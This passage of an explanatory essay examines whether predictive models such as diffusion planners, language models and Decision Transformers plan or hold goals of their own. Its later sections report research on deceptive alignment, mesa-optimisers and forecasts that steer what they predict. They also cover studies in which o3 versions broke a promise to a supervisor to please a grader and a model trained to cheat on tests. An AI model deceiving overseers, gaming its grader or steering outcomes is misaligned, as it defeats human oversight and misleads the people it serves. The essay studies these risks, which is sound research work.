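| Mostly lake, with one narrow corridor | 3–7 | 69% |
| Gift beside the elf's path, with a lake cell between them | 4–5 | 6% |
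| Gift nearby, behind a wall of lake (4 × 4) | 8 | 29% |
| Gift nearby, behind a wall of lake (6 × 6) | 12 | 0% |

The corridor result shows that the model uses the layout of the maze, since a route drawn without regard to the lakes would rarely avoid them. But when a single lake cell blocked the direct path to the gift, the elf usually walked straight through it, even though the detour was short enough for the model to manage. On the 4 × 4 mazes with a long detour, the gift moved in 80% of the failures. Those videos move towards the ending the prompt describes, where the elf touches the gift, but they break the rules of the maze.

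There were only a few mazes of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the model often extends an obvious movement towards the gift without checking whether it is allowed. Newman and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so the network could be comparing routes within a single step. The only comparison they demonstrate is in their scoring program, which knows where the lakes are. The model and the program search together, with the model proposing routes and the program choosing among them.

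### Denoising towards a reward

Robotics researchers deliberately divide the work this way. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Michael Janner, Yilun Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, which denoises a whole trajectory at once. A trajectory is a table in which each column holds the robot's state and action at one time step. The network trains on recorded trajectories with the usual denoising loss. This loss favors plausible trajectories, in which each action leads to the next state, and it is the same whether the recorded robot succeeded or failed.

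The goal enters only during sampling. For a destination, the program overwrites the first and last states with the required ones after every denoising step, and the network fills in a trajectory between them. For a reward, a second network J estimates how much reward a noisy trajectory will earn, and the sampler adds the gradient of J to the score. In terms of the denoiser D, the guess at the clean trajectory becomes

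guided guess = D(x, σ) + σ² ∇J(x)

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle. The robot's height is 0 at the start and the end. Half the recorded trajectories pass above the obstacle, at heights 1, 1, 1, and half pass below it, at −1, −1, −1. The example leaves out the actions. The ideal guess for each of the three heights between the start and the end is then tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of those heights in the noisy trajectory. The reward rises by 3 for each unit of height at the middle position and doesn't depend on the other two heights. A step from σ = 1 to σ = 0.8 moves each height a fifth of the way towards its guided guess.

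| | First height | Middle height | Last height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy trajectory at σ = 1 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Denoiser's guess | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Guess with guidance | −0.29 | 2.71 | −0.29 |
| Trajectory after the step | −0.46 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Denoiser's next guess | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Before the step, the denoiser would have predicted the lower route without guidance, with a height of −0.57 at all three positions. The reward pushed up only the middle height, but the denoiser then changed its predictions for the other two, because no recorded trajectory goes above the obstacle in the middle and below it elsewhere. This consistency comes from the training objective, but the preference for the upper route comes from guidance. Reversing the sign of the reward would lead the same denoiser to produce a route below the obstacle.

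The reward also has to come before the route is settled. If all three heights have reached −0.9 by σ = 0.4, the same reward changes the middle guess from −1 to −0.52, but after the next step the denoiser's guesses are all −1 again. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect when they varied the noise levels at which an image model, DiT-XL, received its class label. On a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise, supplying the label "golden retriever" only between 0.7 and 0.2 produced a recognisable dog. Supplying it at every level outside that range gave a much worse result.

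Image models are usually guided by a class or a prompt. The gradient of log p(c | x), where c is the class, then replaces the reward gradient. *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) proves that this guidance makes samples fit their class better on average. If the scores are exact and the guidance is bounded, finished samples also stay within the range of real examples of the class. This supports the division of labour in the robot example, although the proof doesn't cover arbitrary rewards. In practice, strong guidance can push a sample into regions where the network has learned the score poorly.

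Diffuser's gradient improves one trajectory at a time, so it can get stuck on a route that only looks promising. In 2025, Jaesik Yoon and colleagues proposed *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, which treats partly denoised plans as branches of a tree, evaluates them, and denoises the better ones further. This is search in the full sense, but an explicit program around the denoiser carries it out.

### Images assembled from patches

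A denoiser can also produce new, plausible outputs without representing any of them as a whole. Because a training set is finite, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce the training images. Anything new must come from the network's failure to reach that minimum.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the failure to two limits of convolutional networks, which process an image through small filters. Each output pixel depends mainly on a patch of nearby pixels, and the network applies the same filters everywhere. The best denoiser under these limits has an exact formula. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch in the training images, and then averages the centre pixels of those patches with weights proportional to

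exp(−‖noisy patch − training patch‖² / 2σ²)

As the noise falls, a single patch dominates each average, but distant pixels can match patches from different training images. If the only training images are one black and one white, an unrestricted ideal denoiser can generate only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the formula generates a huge number of black-and-white patterns, in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

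Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. On four datasets of small images, the median r² was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. They fitted only the patch size at each noise level, which shrank during sampling, so the coarse-to-fine order appears here too. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

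*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* describes something similar in Diffuser. Its network uses only nearby time steps for each prediction, and it can join pieces of different recorded trajectories into a route that nobody recorded. If two recorded paths cross, a new path can follow the first to the crossing and the second from there. This only requires nearby steps to be consistent with each other, so no part of the network has to compare complete routes.

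The local account fits networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image, less well. For one such network, the formula's median r² was 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a denoiser that copies whole training images. Where the formula produced a jumble of patches, the network often seemed to produce a coherent object. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that networks with slightly different architectures, trained on the same 1,000 faces and started from the same noise, generated different distributions of images, which neither the data nor locality alone can explain.

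Local denoising breaks down at about the noise levels where the class emerges. When Zhang and colleagues restricted DiT-XL's attention to nearby parts of the image throughout sampling, the model produced small dogs merging into one another. Allowing full attention only between 0.7 and 0.2 gave a much more coherent dog than allowing it only outside that range. The model had been trained with full attention, so some of the damage may come from restricting it only during sampling. But *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) reports the same pattern for handwritten digits, where using a global denoiser only in a middle range of noise levels worked as well as using it throughout.

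*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two coincide. Stripes on one side of a picture help predict stripes on the other because both come from a zebra. At low noise, the nearby stripes are visible, so a small patch is enough. At very high noise, even the whole image reveals nothing about the animal. In between, the whole image still contains evidence of a zebra but a small patch doesn't, so the denoiser needs distant context. The proof assumes that the class accounts for some of the dependence between distant regions. This can fail for a property such as the number of objects, which no region reveals by itself. Whether a route reaches the exit of a maze may be another such property, in which case the proof wouldn't apply.

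## Whether a predictor that plans has goals of its own

Diffuser gets its goal from guidance during sampling, and a language model usually gets one from its prompt, so a predictor can produce a plan without having a goal of its own. There is an argument, though, that predictive training could create such a goal anyway, because so much of the data records people trying to achieve things:

1. Most text comes from people who were pursuing goals.
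2. Predicting such people accurately requires a model of their goals.
3. Modelling a goal includes working out what would serve it.
4. A network that can work out what serves a goal may come to use that ability for a goal of its own.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute. The record of a chess game makes little sense except as the work of two people trying to win, and a model that works out what would help each of them should predict their moves better. The model might rely on stored results of planning rather than plan as it runs, but the experiments on Leela suggest that some networks do compute the consequences of a later move. But a novelist can work out how a murderer would dispose of a body without wanting anyone dead, and the argument so far doesn't explain why a network would go from planning for a character's goals to planning for its own.

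### Represented goals and held goals

A network represents a goal if its hidden states contain information about the goal. It holds a goal if it selects outputs that serve the goal even when neither the prompt nor the imitated text supplies that goal. A held goal should therefore persist across prompts and characters. For example, a network with the goal of keeping conversations going would have to do so whether it was writing as a bored clerk or a friendly assistant.

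A network with a goal of its own should also find a new route to that goal when something blocks the usual one. Rerouting alone is weak evidence, because a network that writes a determined burglar convincingly will also have the burglar try the window when the door is locked. It is stronger evidence if the network keeps pursuing the same goal when it writes a different character.

A held goal should usually cost something in predictive accuracy too. Suppose 60% of stories that begin in a certain way end happily, and a network that favours happy endings gives them 80%. At the token that decides the ending, its average loss is higher than the ideal predictor's by

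0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10

Training therefore discourages the preference, but only weakly. If one token in a thousand decides such an ending, the preference raises the average loss per token by only 0.0001. Ignorance also raises the loss, so to establish a preference, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors favor the same outcome in many unrelated contexts.

This test would not detect one kind of goal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent with some goal other than prediction could predict accurately to get through training. Such an agent would lose no accuracy until it judged that training was over. They call this deceptive alignment. Detecting it would require looking inside the network or testing the network in situations that it judges to be real use.

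### One network, many characters

A popular reply to the argument describes a language model as a simulator, a view that the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. A weather program can simulate a storm moving towards a city, but nobody concludes that it is aiming at the city. Similarly, a language model can write about a detective chasing a thief, work out what would help each of them, and still write that the detective fails if such stories usually end that way. Hubinger and colleagues broadly accept what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which implies that people can direct the same predictor towards very different aims.

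Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. A language model predicting text sometimes infers and represents the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author, and these representations affect what the model writes. Suppose the text so far is "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe that rutabagas are sentient, but a plausible continuation depends on what else a person who does would believe.

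To illustrate the claim, Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Authors of type A believe one set of statements, authors of type B believe another, and authors of type O believe both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. A linear probe identified the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

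The network as a whole has no consistent view of the statements, because its articles contradict one another. Andreas concludes that it isn't an agent, although it can act like a particular author when it has the right hidden state. The authors in this experiment had beliefs but no goals. Andreas also discusses a study by Alec Radford and colleagues that comes a little closer to intentions. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

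In both experiments, the networks represent something about the author and use it, which supports the middle of the argument. But the representation depends on the context. Andreas notes that a language model begins without committing to any set of beliefs, and that each sampled token adds information about the author. If the sampler chooses "sentient" after "rutabagas are", the text now implies an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient. People usually have a purpose before they start writing, but a random draw can change the apparent purpose of a model's text halfway through a sentence.

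The simulator view also has limits. To predict the text about prime factors discussed earlier, a model has to factor the number, which the writer never did, so simulating the writer's steps isn't enough. The view also describes what an accurate predictor does, and several mechanisms could produce the same accuracy. The list in *Conditioning Predictive Models* includes a loose collection of heuristics, a model of the world, an agent that minimises its own loss and a deceptive agent. Good behaviour on the training data doesn't show which of these a model has learned. A simulated schemer with access to a bank account could also move real money, so safety doesn't depend only on whether the network itself has the schemer's goal.

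### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network might come to hold a goal. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what someone optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's designer searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

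Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. The network it finds may also be an optimiser. "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. No programmer chooses the mesa-objective, and it only has to produce good results on the training data. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of the doors.

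By this definition, whether a network has a goal depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone can't establish it. The predictors examined so far don't clearly qualify. The tree network never compares alternatives, the evidence for search in Leela's network is weak, and the Sokoban network learned from rewards. The definition's inventors also acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, so the definition may be too strict or too loose.

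Finding a search inside a language model wouldn't show that the model has a goal of its own. The model might search for a good move when predicting a chess player in the text, and then for a blunder when predicting a beginner. The context would set the objective of each search, as it would under the simulator view. To be a mesa-optimiser with its own goal, the model would need an objective that stays the same when the context changes.

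*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which shares its first author with the 2019 paper, argues that deception is less likely in predictors than in systems trained for other goals, mainly because prediction is a simple objective. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated to specify even for a system that understands the world, so training might more easily produce a network that has a simple, unrelated goal and behaves well for strategic reasons. A network that already models the world needs little more to aim at predicting the next token. Next-token training also doesn't directly reward long-term aims, and it gives a network only a weak incentive to learn about its own situation, which it would need to understand in order to deceive.

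The prediction objective is less simple because the network also has to represent which data it is predicting, for example "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". A good predictor of people also needs machinery for long-term planning, because people pursue long-term aims. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that gradient descent could repurpose this machinery to choose the model's outputs directly. This would fill the gap in the argument, but they offer it as a possibility and expect it mainly when developers add reward training. The comparison depends on how much information a network needs to encode each objective, which nobody knows how to measure in a real language model.

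### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a model whose only goal was accuracy might try to influence the world, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model whose prediction that share prices will fall leads investors to sell, which causes the fall.

For example, suppose investors hold their shares if the model forecasts a less than 50% chance of a price fall, and the price then falls 30% of the time. Otherwise they sell, and the price falls 95% of the time. Forecasts of 30% and 95% are both correct once investors have reacted to them. But the average loss is 0.61 for the first forecast and 0.20 for the second, so a model that chose its forecast to minimize loss, taking its influence into account, would forecast 95% and make a fall much more likely.

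Training on historical data doesn't reward a model for steering the market with its forecasts. The price in the record has already risen or fallen, so the forecast can't affect it, and the best forecast matches how often prices fell in similar circumstances. Likewise, under teacher forcing, a language model's predictions can't affect the text that follows. However, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, training on historical data doesn't teach a model to ignore its influence either. The data contain no cases where its forecast could have changed the outcome but should not have, so a model that would steer the market and one that wouldn't can have the same training loss and behave differently only once people act on their forecasts.

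Further training on new outcomes wouldn't necessarily reward steering. Suppose developers repeatedly train the model to match the outcomes that follow its forecasts. If it starts by forecasting a 40% chance that prices fall, they fall 30% of the time and its forecast moves to 30%. If it starts at 60%, they fall 95% of the time and its forecast moves to 95%. Both final forecasts are self-fulfilling, but training doesn't favour the one with the lower loss, because the updates don't account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. If developers instead used reinforcement learning, letting the model try various forecasts and rewarding each for its accuracy, 95% would get a higher reward than 30%, and training would favour causing the fall.

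Language models also influence their successors, because people copy a model's text onto websites and later models train on it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model's training data can contain something like self-reference when a close predecessor has influenced that data. This process favours text that people choose to copy, which could be useful or persuasive and need not be predictable. The pressure is much weaker than a reward, because the earlier model receives no update for having spread its text.

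One proposed safeguard is to ask the model for a forecast that assumes everyone will ignore it as the result of a random draw. If investors who see no forecast hold their shares, the model should answer 30%. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this safeguard, partly because other AI systems might anticipate the forecast and act on it anyway. They worry about steering because the most predictable future is unlikely to be good for people.

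### Predictors that take a goal as input

Return-conditioned sequence models show that a predictor can produce purposeful behaviour without holding a goal. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its training data list states, actions and the total reward still to come at each step, and it learns to predict the actions. If a user enters a high reward, the network generates actions that tended to come before such a reward in the data. An ideal version of the same network would behave like an agent that does badly if the user entered a low reward. Because the aim changes with the input, there is no sign of a persistent goal.

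Such a model also differs from an agent that maximises reward. Suppose a safe action always earns five points, while a gamble earns ten points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of one point. An agent that maximises average reward would choose the safe action. An ideal predictor asked for ten points would always gamble, because only gamblers ever earned ten. As with training on won games, the model reproduces the actions that accompanied success in the data.

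The data need not specify the goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order while avoiding walls. A transformer learned from agents in a simple grid, and a recurrent network learned from a simulated four-legged robot whose joints it had to control. The data contained only observations and actions, with no rewards, task descriptions or labels for the current destination. The networks also learned to predict the next observation when the researchers included that task in the training loss.

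In the grid version, linear probes could read which destination an agent was heading for. The probability they gave to the correct one rose as the agent's movements provided more evidence. To test whether the networks could use this information, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate linear controller for each destination. While it is switched on, it changes the hidden state e at a middle layer to

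e + Ue

where U is a matrix that the controller learned. They left the original network unchanged. By switching controllers on in the right order, they could make it complete longer courses, in orders that had not occurred in training, with a high success rate. Control worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probes still worked well at the last layer. The later layers seem to turn a destination into individual movements.

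This is strong evidence that a next-action predictor can represent a subgoal and carry it out over many steps. Some of the skill may come from the controllers, which were trained on labelled examples of better behaviour than in the original training data. But a single linear change per destination is unlikely to contain all the knowledge needed to walk there and avoid walls, so most of that knowledge was probably already in the network.

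The networks did not pursue new combinations of subgoals by themselves. When Kobayashi and colleagues sampled actions in the normal way, the chance of completing one of the new courses was around one in a million. This shows that the networks combined subgoals in ways similar to those in the data. It wasn't a failure to reach a known goal, because nothing in the input specified which order to follow. With the controllers, the researchers supplied the order. They later trained a second network to choose subgoals, first from unlabelled recordings of behaviour and then from a reward for finishing the whole course. That system succeeded where ordinary reinforcement learning on the actions failed. It used the predictor's ability to reach each destination and learned from the reward which destinations to combine.

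### What reward training adds

Training with rewards could affect a language model in two ways. It might only select which character the model simulates, such as a helpful assistant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ideal solution to reward training with a penalty for drifting from the original model supports this hypothesis, because it only reweights the texts that the original model could write. But real training seldom reaches the ideal solution. If the model only ever has to write one helpful character, gradient descent could instead discard the rest of the simulation and keep only the part that works out how to get the desired result, in which case the goal would belong to the network as much as to the character.

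Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for one goal, the approval of the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want behaves the same as one that does what earns a high score. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much those beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

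Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them with a next-token loss. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may treat a grader's preference as a test if the prompt states it.

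The conflict between the two authorities matters because, when documents in preliminary experiments described only one authority's preference, models often assumed that the others would agree. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The two-authority version correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please on short programming tasks.

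Højmark and colleagues applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Saved version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior little. Believing that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotes, later versions also sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't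 simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

This comes closer to a held goal than the results from purely predictive training. Changing what earns approval is like blocking the usual route, and the late version switched to the behaviour it believed would earn approval. It did so on various tasks and against the wishes of the people it was supposed to serve. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they tested mainly coding. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The result would also fit the conditioning hypothesis if the rewards selected a character who tries to please graders. Repeating the test while the model writes as different characters would help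 separate these possibilities.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The difference could come from the models, their training tasks or the amount of training. Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, so the effect depends on the kind of behaviour that is rewarded.

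Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies why such traits spread and introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* explores one possible pressure in a toy model and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

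A simple calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick for success, which the model tries in 20% of its attempts at that task. It reasons about the grader in 0.5% of its attempts at every task, and both approaches always succeed. In 100,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task, training rewards each trick 2,000 times and reasoning about the grader 500 times. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only 200 rewards, while reasoning about the grader still gets 500. Reasoning about the grader gets more rewards than any one trick once there are more than 40 kinds of task. If the model initially reasoned about the grader a tenth as often, that threshold would be 400. *Physics of RL* finds roughly this kind of trade-off, where greater variety makes up for a lower starting probability.

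General traits can also be desirable. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, for traits such as truthfulness. The traits carried over to new subjects, and the model became more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The results were much weaker in the other models they tested. This resistance suggests that rewards can make some dispositions depend less on the role that the prompt assigns. However, a model might also resist these prompts because it has learned to recognise and refuse harmful roles, which wouldn't require a general goal of being truthful.
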